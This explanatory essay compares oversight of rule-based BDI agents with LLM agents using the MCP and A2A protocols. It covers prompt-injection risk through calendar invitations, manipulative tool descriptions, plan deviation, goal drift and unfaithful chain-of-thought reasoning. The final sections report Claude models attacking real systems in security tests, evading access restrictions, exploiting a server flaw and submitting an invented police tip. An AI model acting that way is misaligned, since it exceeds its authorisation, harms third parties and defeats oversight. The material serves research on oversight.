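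To make these checks manageable, Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening (□ B ¬bad), instead of the ideal result that nothing bad ever happens (□ ¬bad). Fisher said in a talk that this verifies what the system tries to do and why, not what it does.

Their cruise-control agent illustrates the difference. They proved that the car accelerates only when the agent believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. A separate part of the software calculates the safe distance, using a formula that other researchers had proved would prevent collisions. If the distance sensor is wrong, the agent can accelerate into the car ahead without violating the property they proved.

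A rule can also lose some of its content when engineers translate it into beliefs. Under the Rules of the Air, two aircraft that meet head-on must turn right. Webster and colleagues proved that when their agent believes there is an intruder on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. A route planner that the proof does not cover handles the turn to the right. They used the same formula for two other rules on avoiding collisions, because all the agent can do in each case is change phase.

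Dennis and colleagues see this narrowness as partly an advantage because it forces engineers to state their assumptions about the world. In another example, a robot searches a grid for a person trapped in rubble. The checker proves that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The robot will therefore find the person, but only if its sensors and motors work and the person stays still. An overseer can judge whether these three conditions are realistic. For the satellites, the team also assumed that no agent would send corrupted or malicious messages, which would be a much riskier assumption in an open network.

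Someone also has to choose which property to verify. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an aircraft agent that ranks its plans by how ethical they are, and verified that it acts unethically only when it has no better option. The proof takes the ranking as given. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that it is still unclear which properties an ethical agent should have, because some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also argue that asking the people affected for their values does not guarantee a correct system.

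### Answering "why did you do that?"

Stored goals and beliefs also help explain an agent's actions afterward. If the manager asks why the agent mailed the colleague, the reason can be found in the Jason program's stored belief that it had already tried the phone. Winikoff has also written about using such "why?" questions to debug agent programs.

The manager can test the explanation by restoring the agent's earlier state, removing that belief and running the interpreter again to see whether the agent phones. An explanation made up afterwards would probably fail this test.

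Dennis and colleagues expect regulators to need explanations like this after an accident or a near miss, covering what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. If an aircraft taxies without permission, investigators can check the agent's stored beliefs to see whether it believed that it had clearance. If it did, they should look at the radio link and the software that reads its messages. If it did not, the fault is in the agent's plans.

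A BDI agent's current state may not explain what it did earlier, because the interpreter removes an intention when its plan finishes and beliefs change as new information arrives. A reliable explanation needs a log, made at each choice, of the agent's beliefs, the applicable plans and the selected plan.

An accurate explanation may also be hard to use. The full explanation for an aircraft that has polled its sensors hundreds of times could run to many pages, and a program that shortens it needs a way to identify which beliefs mattered. The stored data don't explain the plans themselves, either. If the manager asks why the agent tries the phone before mail, the program can show only that the phone plan comes first. The programmer knows the reason for that order, but others can look it up only if she documented it.

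### Why these methods don't transfer directly to an LLM

Readable plans let engineers write rules about an agent's choices that were precise enough for a program to check, and let investigators tell a bad plan from a false belief. But an agent still had too many possible runs to test one by one, and its beliefs could still be false.

Many LLM agents lack the data that both methods rely on. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) describe a trend towards "eliminativism", in which developers leave out explicit beliefs, goals and intentions as unnecessary. They consider this dangerous because it weakens the basis for engineering such agents properly.

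The rule about taxi clearance refers to two named beliefs, and the BDI interpreter selects plans by looking up such beliefs. An LLM may well process the information that the tower has given clearance, but it does so across many numerical values. It has no labelled entry for the rule to refer to and no written plan whose condition depends on that entry.

An LLM agent's inputs are also much harder to list. Dennis and colleagues could look in a short piece of code to find every belief that the satellite's sensors might produce, and even then they had to leave some out. An LLM reads free text, which is split into words and word fragments called tokens. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten tokens. Testers can sample these inputs and estimate how often the agent goes wrong, but the estimate applies only to inputs like the ones they sampled.

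A developer can still prove things about the host because it is ordinary code. For example, a developer might use a model checker to show that the host never runs the mail tool without a recorded approval, whatever the LLM writes. The proof for the cruise-control agent was similar in that it held whatever the sensors reported. But the proof about the host would cover only whether a message can go out, not whether the LLM chooses to send one.

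The manager faces the same difficulty when she asks an LLM agent why it sent the mail. She gets a fluent answer, but it is newly generated text, and there is no stored belief she can remove to test it. The closest she can come is to delete a sentence from the conversation and run the model again, which has the same limits as any other rerun of an LLM.

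## MCP and A2A: descriptions in text, choices made by a model

The manager can't look up why an LLM agent chose mail, but she can read nearly everything that passed between the agent's host and its tools. Many hosts exchange these messages through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current specification dates from 28 July 2026. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits.

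### What the model reads about a tool

In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools. The host sends each server a `tools/list` request and passes the answers to the LLM. A mail server might return this entry:

```
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send an email message to one person",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Email address" },
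      "text": { "type": "string", "description": "Body of the message" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "text"]
  },
  "annotations": { "destructiveHint": false }
}
```

The schema improves on OAA's template for the same service, `send(mail, ToPerson, Msg)`. Each argument has a name, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter, and the `required` list shows which ones the caller must supply.

MCP has no counterpart to OAA's matching rule, so the model reads the tool descriptions and picks one that suits the request. This lets the system handle far more variation between developers. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) analysed the descriptions of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 entries named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. An LLM can read any of the 78 and fill it in without the shared vocabulary that OAA agents would have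 needed.

An administrator still has some control over the list of tools. Model Context Protocol allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's authorization covers, so an agent without permission to send mail need never see the mail tool. But a server can change its list, and it notifies only the clients that have subscribed to changes. To restrict the agent to reviewed descriptions, the administrator has to make the host compare each new list with the reviewed one.

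### A call that stops to ask

Suppose the model chooses mail. The host sends the server this call, along with some data about the protocol version and the client:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_mail",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "colleague@example.com",
      "text": "The meeting is now at 4:00."
    }
  }
}
```

Usually the server does the work and returns a result. If the attempt fails, for example because the address is invalid, the result contains an error message, which the host should pass to the model. The model then decides whether to correct the address, try the phone or give up. In the Jason program, a written plan determined what to do next.

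The server can also stop before it acts and ask for something, such as a missing detail or a confirmation. Earlier versions of MCP allowed this too, but the server had to keep a connection open while it waited. Now it returns an answer like this one:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_send": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
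        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Send this to colleague@example.com?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } }
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "c2VuZC1tYWlsLTE..."
  }
}
```

The host shows the manager the question, then repeats the original call under a new `id`, adding her answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. That string holds whatever information the server needs about the first attempt, so the server doesn't have to store anything between the two calls.

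The mail server's developer decides whether the server requests confirmation. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to have its tools request it before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. A careless or dishonest developer can leave the request out. An accepted confirmation also doesn't prove that a person saw the request, because Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* allows the client to get the answer from the user "or other sources", which could include another program.

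An approval should also cover only the message the manager approved. Because `requestState` passes through the client, a faulty or hostile client could alter it or attach it to a different call. If the string affects what the server will authorize, the server must be able to detect tampering. The specification also recommends tying the string to the user, a short expiry time and the details of the original call. If the string isn't tied to those details, the manager's approval of one message might release another with different text. Even with all three protections, the approved message could be sent twice unless the server records which approvals it has used.

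According to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate (2026), a server may now ask questions only while it is processing a client's request. Every question therefore follows from something the user or the agent started, which makes it easier to trace.

### Four hints about risk

A server can attach hints about what a tool does. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) describes the four hints that concern behaviour and suggests how a host could respond to each.

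| Hint | Question | Assumed answer if the hint is missing | Possible response by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No | If yes, skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes | If yes, warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, retry after a failure |
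| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes | If yes, check its output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, but many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The hints also leave out some risks. The mail tool above adds a message and destroys nothing, so its developer can reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. But nobody can recall the message once it is sent, and a host that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would send it without asking.

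Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a hint that it can't trust. A server can declare a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. If the host skips confirmation because of that hint, it removes a check that might have prevented the deletion. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client has to decide which servers to trust. OAA's utility numbers had a similar weakness, because developers used them to rate their own agents.

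The hints are more useful inside an organisation that runs its own servers and can hold their developers accountable. But in March 2026, most clients trusted a server once it was installed, and none showed the hints in their approval prompts. If an organisation needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the Model Context Protocol guidance is to use network controls or a sandbox.

Each hint describes a single tool, but the danger often comes from a combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison coined the name "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that handles the manager's meeting has all three, because it reads her calendar, anyone can put text into that calendar by sending her an invitation, and the agent can send mail. An LLM can't reliably distinguish the text of an invitation from the manager's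 instructions. In OAA, a sentence in an appointment would presumably have had no effect on the notification agent's rules.

A host can reduce this risk without relying on the model. For instance, it could require approval for every outgoing message once the agent has read anything from outside. To apply such a rule automatically, the host needs information on which tools read private data and which bring in outside text. Several proposals for new hints, including one from GitHub and OpenAI, would supply this information, but they were still drafts or at an early stage in March 2026.

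### The meeting notification in an LLM host

In a host with calendar, staff directory, mail and phone tools, the manager types "Tell my colleague that the meeting is now at 4:00."

1. The host sends the LLM her sentence and the descriptions of all the tools.
2. The LLM writes a call to the calendar tool. The result shows that the colleague is in a conference room until 3:30.
3. It writes a call to the directory tool, which returns her email address and the room's phone number.
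4. It writes a call to `send_mail`. The host checks the call and forwards it to the mail server.
5. The server asks for confirmation, the manager agrees, and the server sends the message.

OAA's notification agent took much the same steps, but it followed written rules. In the LLM host, no program outside the model contains a rule to check the calendar first or to prefer mail to the phone. On another run, the model might skip the calendar or have the phone tool ring the conference room.

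| Hook | OAA | LLM host with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Capability declaration | Templates that the facilitator matched by rule | Text and schemas that the model interprets. The host can remove a tool before the model sees it |
| Readable request | The `notify` goal and the later requests, all in ICL | Each tool call. The manager's own request stays in English |
| Routing choice | Predictable with `can_solve`, and adjustable through a meta-agent | Visible once the model has written the call |
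| Plan or subgoals | In the notification agent's rules, for anyone with access to its code | Inside the model. The calls appear as it writes them |
| Record of commitments | Triggers, which another program could list and remove | None for ordinary calls. A long job may have a handle |
| Permission, refusal and interruption | An operator could stop a whole agent | The host can refuse a single call, and the server can ask first |
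| Trace of who did what | Messages with context labels | A call log, and trace identifiers if each program passes them on |

The LLM host controls permission better than OAA because it handles every MCP tool call and can stop any of them. Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that hosts log tool use for audits, but it requires neither.

Companies can also check calls outside the host. When a call is sent over the web, its headers must now give the method and the tool's name, so a gateway between host and server can block every call to `send_mail` without reading the call's contents. Servers reject calls whose headers and contents don't match. The gateway works much like the filter on KQML's performatives and has a similar limitation, because a server's developer can give a tool that sends mail any name.

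The new specification standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so an auditor can follow a call from the host through the MCP server to whatever the server contacts next, as one could with OAA's context labels. But each MCP server's developer has to make sure the server passes the identifiers on.

The record of commitments is weaker. Under an optional extension called Tasks, a server can answer a call with a handle that the client uses to check on or cancel a long-running job. An earlier version let clients request a list of jobs, but the maintainers removed that request because, without sessions, servers had no safe way to limit the list to the right client. If the host loses the handle for a scheduled reminder, it can't find the job again by asking the server for a list.

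### How wording and order change the choice

When a model chooses among tools by reading their descriptions, rewording a description can change the model's choice even if the tools do the same thing. In controlled experiments by Faghih and colleagues (2025), GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original ones. The team then compared various edits with one another and checked how well the results held across 17 models. *BiasBusters* gave seven LLMs a choice of tools with equivalent functions. The models either fixated on one provider or favoured tools listed early.

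Two studies from 2026 used newer models and varied one thing at a time. Li and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on five tasks such as sending an email or getting a weather report. For each task they used 50 requests and offered the model two, three or five tools, all capable of the task. The tools in each comparison differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. They rotated the order so that each tool appeared in each position equally often.

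To separate the effect of the wording from that of the position, they modelled the probability that the LLM picks tool *i* as

Pr(*Y* = *i*) = exp(*βx<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*βx<sub>j</sub>* + *γ<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the tool has the more common form of the name or schema (or the fuller description) and 0 if it has the other form. *β* measures how strongly the LLM prefers the first form, and *γ<sub>i</sub>* how strongly it prefers position *i*. If position makes no difference, the odds that the LLM picks a tool of the first form over one of the other form are *e<sup>β</sup>* to 1.

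Schemas had the largest effect. Among the effects that differed clearly from zero, the median size was 3.82 for schemas (odds of about 46 to 1) and 1.48 for server names (about 4.4 to 1). Models mostly preferred separate fields to a single field that grouped everything. They also tended to make more calls when descriptions explained the parameters or the results.

The name of a single field could affect which tool a model chose. When two mail tools were otherwise identical, renaming one tool's recipient field from `to` to `recipient_id` reduced its share of the calls to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming the field to `receiver` left it with 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, not an email address. In OAA, changing `ToPerson` to `RecipientId` would have made no difference, because unification ignores the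 names of variables.

However, when a request asked to send a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second, so they were not choosing at random. The team turned off the models' reasoning mode where possible, and a model that reasons before choosing may be less sensitive to such details.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether praise in a tool's description affects a model's choice of tool. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools, one of which sometimes had phrases such as "world-class" in its description. Every pair appeared in both orders. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. When the descriptions were identical, the tool listed first got about 86% of the choices. In an earlier exploratory study, Claude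 Sonnet 4.6 favoured the tool listed second.

Praise could also lead a model to choose a tool that could not do the job. This happened when the tool's limit was a number, as with a mail tool that could reach only 3 of the 120 people in the request. Across four such applications, nano chose the inadequate tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. When Wang put the limits into separate fields and removed the praise, nano chose correctly in 88% of trials. But it had reached 84% with ordinary prose and no praise, so most of the improvement came from removing the praise. Adding a warning about commercial tools to the models' instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models.

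Wang recommends that public lists of tools state limits as fields, hide sales text from agents and randomize the order. MCP can already express some limits in a form that software can check. For example, a tool's schema can restrict a list of recipients to three entries, and the host could then drop the tool from any job with more recipients. Randomizing the order conflicts with the protocol's recommendation that servers return their tools in the same order each time. A constant order saves money by letting the host reuse earlier computation, but it also gives the same tools an advantage in every conversation. A host could shuffle the list itself and give up those savings.

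An administrator can run tests like these on her own tools before she deploys an agent. For example, she can reword the description of the mail tool and measure how often the model picks it over the phone tool for a few hundred typical requests. She has to repeat the test when she changes the model or adds a tool.

### A2A: handing a task to another agent

MCP connects an agent to tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another, possibly at a different company. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how A2A works.

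An agent advertises itself in an Agent Card, a structured document that lists its capabilities and the addresses where other programs can reach it. Clients get the card from the agent's own server or from a catalogue. The card is much like an entry in a FIPA directory, and in both cases the client has to trust the publisher's description. A digital signature can show only who published a card and that nobody has changed it since.

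Suppose the colleague works for another company, which has its own assistant agent. The manager's agent sends the assistant a message with the new meeting time. If the assistant can answer at once, it replies with a message. Otherwise it returns a task, which has an identifier and a state that both sides can follow. A task can end as completed, cancelled, failed or rejected. It can also pause in the state `input-required` or `auth-required` until the client supplies information or credentials. The assistant might pause to ask whether the news is urgent enough to interrupt a customer meeting, and the host could then ask the manager.

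A rejected task is an explicit refusal, as in FIPA, and a paused task is a natural point to bring in a person. But the manager's side has only the state that the assistant reports. Editing its copy of that state would not change what the assistant does, whereas deleting an intention in a BDI agent changes the agent's behavior.

A2A also deliberately hides how the other agent works, so that companies can cooperate without revealing proprietary methods. The manager's agent can't see whether the assistant plans to write, phone or ask a third agent to do it.

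Predoaia and colleagues built a system that turned plain-language descriptions into formal models for software developers, once with MCP and once with A2A. A coordinating agent sent the description to a second agent, which produced the model. A third agent checked the model's syntax, and a fourth used an LLM to compare the model with the description. If either found a fault, the coordinating agent asked for another attempt. With MCP, the team had to write its own code to keep track of conversations and tasks. A2A provided for both but was considerably more complex to implement.

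In both versions, the coordinating agent followed a fixed loop, and anyone reading the code could tell which agent would act next. So using A2A or MCP does not by itself make orchestration implicit.

### What a score of 1 out of 12 measures

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined five protocols as they stood in June 2026. They asked whether each one supported groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents that must agree on whether a system design meets legal requirements. They gave a protocol two points for each criterion it fully supported and one point for each it partially supported.

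| Criterion | What the protocol would have to define | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join and leave the group and get their roles | 0 | 1 |
| Deliberation | How they challenge and answer each other's arguments | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | How the group turns individual positions into a decision | 0 | 0 |
| Dissent | How the record of the decision preserves minority views | 0 | 0 |
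| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | 0 | 0 |
| Audit and replay | A tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision | 1 | 0 |
| Total out of 12 | | 1 | 1 |

The other three protocols scored between 0 and 2. Kang and Diponegoro conclude that rules for group decisions need a separate layer above the existing protocols.

Group decision-making is narrower than oversight, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the manager can supervise her own agent. MCP scored zero for human escalation even though its servers could already ask the user questions during a call. Kang and Diponegoro did not count this feature because it has no rule for when a group's decision must go to a person. They also assessed only what a protocol defines, so a host that showed a person every call and waited for approval would not have improved MCP's score.

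The score for audits predates the July specification. MCP received its point partly because it tracked sessions, which the new version no longer does, and partly because tool calls return structured results. The new trace identifiers make calls easier to connect, but they don't show whether someone has altered the log. A2A's official Traceability extension also adds identifiers for following a task across systems, but it received no credit because it doesn't show tampering either. Developers could add the missing features to A2A as further extensions, since the protocol lets them define new data, methods and task states. Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed an extension for governance.

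### Responsibility along a chain

If the other company's assistant passes the job to a phone service, the manager's agent does not deal directly with that service. The agent may not be told that the service exists, because the assistant's owner may prefer not to reveal its suppliers.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that each agent in a chain be accountable for the next one. The assistant would monitor the phone service and write a short report, for instance that the colleague answered at 2:10 and heard the message. It would sign this report cryptographically and include it when reporting to the manager's agent. The manager's agent would then have to judge only how well the assistant monitors others, which a trusted third party could certify.

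The signature prevents the assistant from later denying that it vouched for the call, but it could have signed without checking whether anyone picked up the phone. In a longer chain, the manager would depend on more such reports, each from an agent she knows less about.

Tomašev and colleagues would also limit what agents may delegate. Under their rule of "contract-first decomposition", an agent delegates a task only if somebody can verify the outcome, and otherwise divides it into smaller parts until each can be verified. Delivery of the news is hard to verify from the phone service's report alone. The agents could instead ask the colleague to accept an updated calendar invitation, because the manager's agent can check the acceptance directly.

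Verifying an action afterwards is too late if nobody can undo it. Tomašev and colleagues would set stricter conditions for irreversible tasks, such as sending an external email, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. MCP's four hints don't include this distinction.

Each agent in the chain may also pass on a request without questioning it, so a small misunderstanding at the start reaches the last agent uncorrected. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and check them with the delegator or a person. With LLM agents, this safeguard would depend on the model's judgement.

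Their proposal for permissions depends less on judgement or honest reporting. When an agent delegates part of a task, it passes on only the access that part requires. The manager's agent may be able to read her whole mailbox and calendar, but the assistant gets only the colleague's name and the new time, and the phone service gets a number and a sentence to read out. If an agent behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel the permissions along the whole chain. A dishonest phone service could still lie about the call, but it could not read the manager's mail.

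## What an LLM agent's stated plan tells an overseer

An LLM agent can also write out a plan before it acts, and the host can show that plan to the manager. For the moved meeting, it might read:

1. Check the colleague's calendar.
2. Phone her if she is free.
3. Otherwise, send her an email.

If a BDI agent stored these steps as an intention, an overseer could read them to see what the agent would attempt next, because its interpreter executes them directly. The LLM's plan is only text in the conversation. Before each call, the model processes the plan along with the rest of the conversation, including the tool descriptions and calendar entries, and it may send the email without checking the calendar. If the manager strikes out the phone call, the model will probably comply, but no other program enforces the change.

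An LLM agent's stated plan still influences the model, so it may be a fairly good guide to what the agent will do. Researchers have to measure how good a guide it is, because they can't work that out from the agent's code.

### Announced plans and actual steps

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three LLMs write a plan for each task and then carry out the task in a ReAct loop with the plan in view. The models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, were recent but not among the strongest available. A rule-based checker counted a plan as kept if the agent completed every step the checker could score, in the announced order, even if it took other actions in between.

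| Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, from lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% |
| Household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld) | 22–27% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 42–68% |

Agents were much less likely to keep to long plans. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

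These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checker agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34). An overseer who compares a log with a plan will have the same trouble deciding whether an action counts as a given step. In a BDI agent, by contrast, the intention stack shows which step the interpreter is on.

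An agent may have a good reason to depart from its plan, for instance if it finds that the colleague is on a flight. But the manager's approval covers only the original steps.

A sensible-looking plan was also a poor predictor of the agent's success. On ALFWorld, an LLM judge gave DeepSeek's plans an average of 2.84 out of 3, yet the agent completed only 48% of the tasks when it worked from those plans in the ReAct loop. Across all the planning methods Oota and colleagues tried, the correlation between a plan's score and task success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which limits how strong the correlation could be, but it also means an overseer couldn't have used the scores to predict the failures.

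An overseer can instead write the plan herself. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix reported bugs. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and then validate the patch. The team scored each run as

compliance = (*C* × *O* × *F*)<sup>1/3</sup>

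where *C* is the share of the four phases that the agent went through, *O* is the share that it began in the right order, and *F* falls below 1 if the agent added other kinds of phases. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch without any tests has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, so it scores 0.63.

Compliance with the plan differed between models. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the test that reproduces the bug, whereas Devstral-small followed the phases in order but added others. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and increased the number of successful repairs. Average compliance was 13% lower on a harder set of bugs.

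Removing a phase from the instructions made the agents less successful even when they had usually ignored that phase, so the plan affected them even where they didn't follow it. An overseer who edits such a plan can expect the edit to have some effect, but not necessarily the one she wants.

### Drifting from the goal

An agent can also stray from the goal behind its plan. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its instructions, and measures it over conversations of more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents it tested drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and something in their environment pushed them towards a different goal.

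Newer agents drift less from their goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested agents in a stock-trading simulation with instructions to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, and recent models largely kept to that goal under pressure. But when they started from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted its behaviour and failed to correct it. This could also happen in an office if a host starts a job with a cheap model and then hands the conversation to a better one.

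The manager would still find the right goal in the conversation, where her instruction is recorded, but that would not tell her whether the agent was still pursuing it. In a BDI agent, the interpreter works on the stored goal, and another agent's log does not affect that goal unless some plan uses the log.

### Planning against hidden rules

A plan may fail even if the agent follows it exactly. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested this without relying on the models' explanations. It specified 50 tasks in PDDL, a formal language for defining when each action is possible and what it changes. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital patients to beds. The LLMs saw only an English description, while a checker applied the hidden formal rules to every action. Ten of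 the tasks were impossible, such as a delivery to a city that had lost its only truck.

The team ran the tasks in two ways. Offline, the LLM had to submit a complete plan or declare the task impossible. Online, it acted one step at a time through tools and could check the current state at any time, but any action that broke the rules ended the run. The experiment used four models, six prompting methods offline and three agent designs online, for a total of 1,800 runs.

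The best offline combination, GPT-4o prompted to think step by step, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%), while the best online one, GPT-4o in a ReAct loop, solved 16 (40%). The online setting was not inherently harder, because an agent could have read the whole task in four calls, made the same plan as offline and then carried it out. The team proved that this would work at least as well if the agent had enough calls, and it had enough for every plan that succeeded offline.

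The online agents probably committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan. They checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. Forbidden actions ended 84% of the failed runs on solvable tasks. A real mail server would usually return an error and let the agent try again, so the test was stricter than many offices.

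Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents, which didn't stop to reconsider. But a bold agent in the Tileworld made a whole plan before acting, and an overseer could have read it. An agent that chooses each action as it goes is just as committed but has no whole plan to read.

A second LLM call could not replace an outside check. In one of the online designs, the same model reviewed each proposed action before the agent took it, but the reviewer saw only the conversation and couldn't check the state directly. The review did not raise the success rate for any model, and the agents in that design recognised none of the impossible tasks. The team recommends using ordinary software to block invalid actions.

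### Recognising an impossible task

The agents almost always tried something. Across all models and methods, they correctly declared a task impossible in 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), and they wrongly called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs.

A single-minded BDI agent drops an intention once it no longer believes success is possible. To follow that rule, an agent must notice that the task is impossible and then stop. The test can't show which of these steps the LLMs failed at. With a BDI agent, a tester could check its stored beliefs to find out.

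Like an LLM agent, PRS could rarely prove a goal impossible, but it stopped when it ran out of plans. An LLM agent can keep generating new attempts, so it needs an external limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

The test used versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from the summer of 2024, along with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models and Google has reached Gemini 4. The team chose models without built-in reasoning because other researchers had designed the prompting methods for such models. In a separate study from 2024, an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, recognised 27% of impossible block-stacking problems. The figures of 40% and 8.9% are therefore poor estimates for current agents, which plan much better. An overseer would have to include impossible tasks in her own tests to find out whether a current agent recognises them.

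### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. To test faithfulness, they often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it.

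Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often used a hint without mentioning it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that those models also rarely acknowledged hints that had influenced them. Similarly, an agent that picked a mail tool because the tool's description said "world-class" might give a different reason or none.

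*Lie to Me* (2026), a more recent study, found higher rates of faithful reasoning, but the rates depended on the grading method. One automated grader rated 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, and another rated 82.6%. Models were less likely to acknowledge hints that exerted social pressure than hints that involved breaking a rule.

In the same study, three of the models mentioned the hint in 93–98% of their reasoning traces but in only 0–5% of their final answers. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. If the manager asks the agent why it sent an email, she gets something like the final answer, so she would do better to read the reasoning from before the tool call, if the host has kept it.

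Some of that reasoning may come too late to affect the model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), also cited in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numerical values, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as accurately as an LLM that read the entire trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a related finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. In HuggingGPT, ChatGPT similarly wrote its reasons after it had named its choice.

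### What a reader can still learn

Written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well, according to two studies from 2025 that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites. An LLM can probably choose between phone and email without writing anything first, but to find an hour that suits six people, it may have to list when each is free. If it copies one of those times wrongly, the meeting will probably be at the wrong hour, and a reader can find the mistake. Levy and colleagues suggest seeing such text as a written part of the computation rather than as a message to a reader.

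A model's stated reasoning can also help investigators after something has gone wrong. In 2026, Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to SecurityWeek, one model's reasoning treated its targets as part of the authorised exercise 87% of the time, raised the possibility of an unrelated victim 1% of the time, and contained no doubts about whether the model had permission. This suggests that the model had a false belief about its situation, much like the false belief about clearance that an investigator might find in an aircraft agent.

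Two other models in these incidents, including Claude Mythos 5, had reasoned that they were in a simulation. Anthropic tested whether this belief explained the attacks by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked. So the belief was probably not the whole reason, although the edits may not have fully convinced the model.

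The manager could run a similar test on the Jason agent by removing one belief. For an LLM, the investigators had to guess which sentences to change, and a single rerun is weaker evidence. The result also shows that a stated concern may do little to restrain an LLM agent, whereas Webster and colleagues could prove that their aircraft would not taxi unless it believed it had clearance.

### When something blocks the agent

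After a failure, the Jason agent can try only the plans in its library, which an overseer can read in advance, whereas an LLM agent can try an approach that nobody has written down.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from the company's own work with Claude. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, or got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In others, it used a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. One of these forms was on a police department's tip page, where Claude submitted an invented tip.

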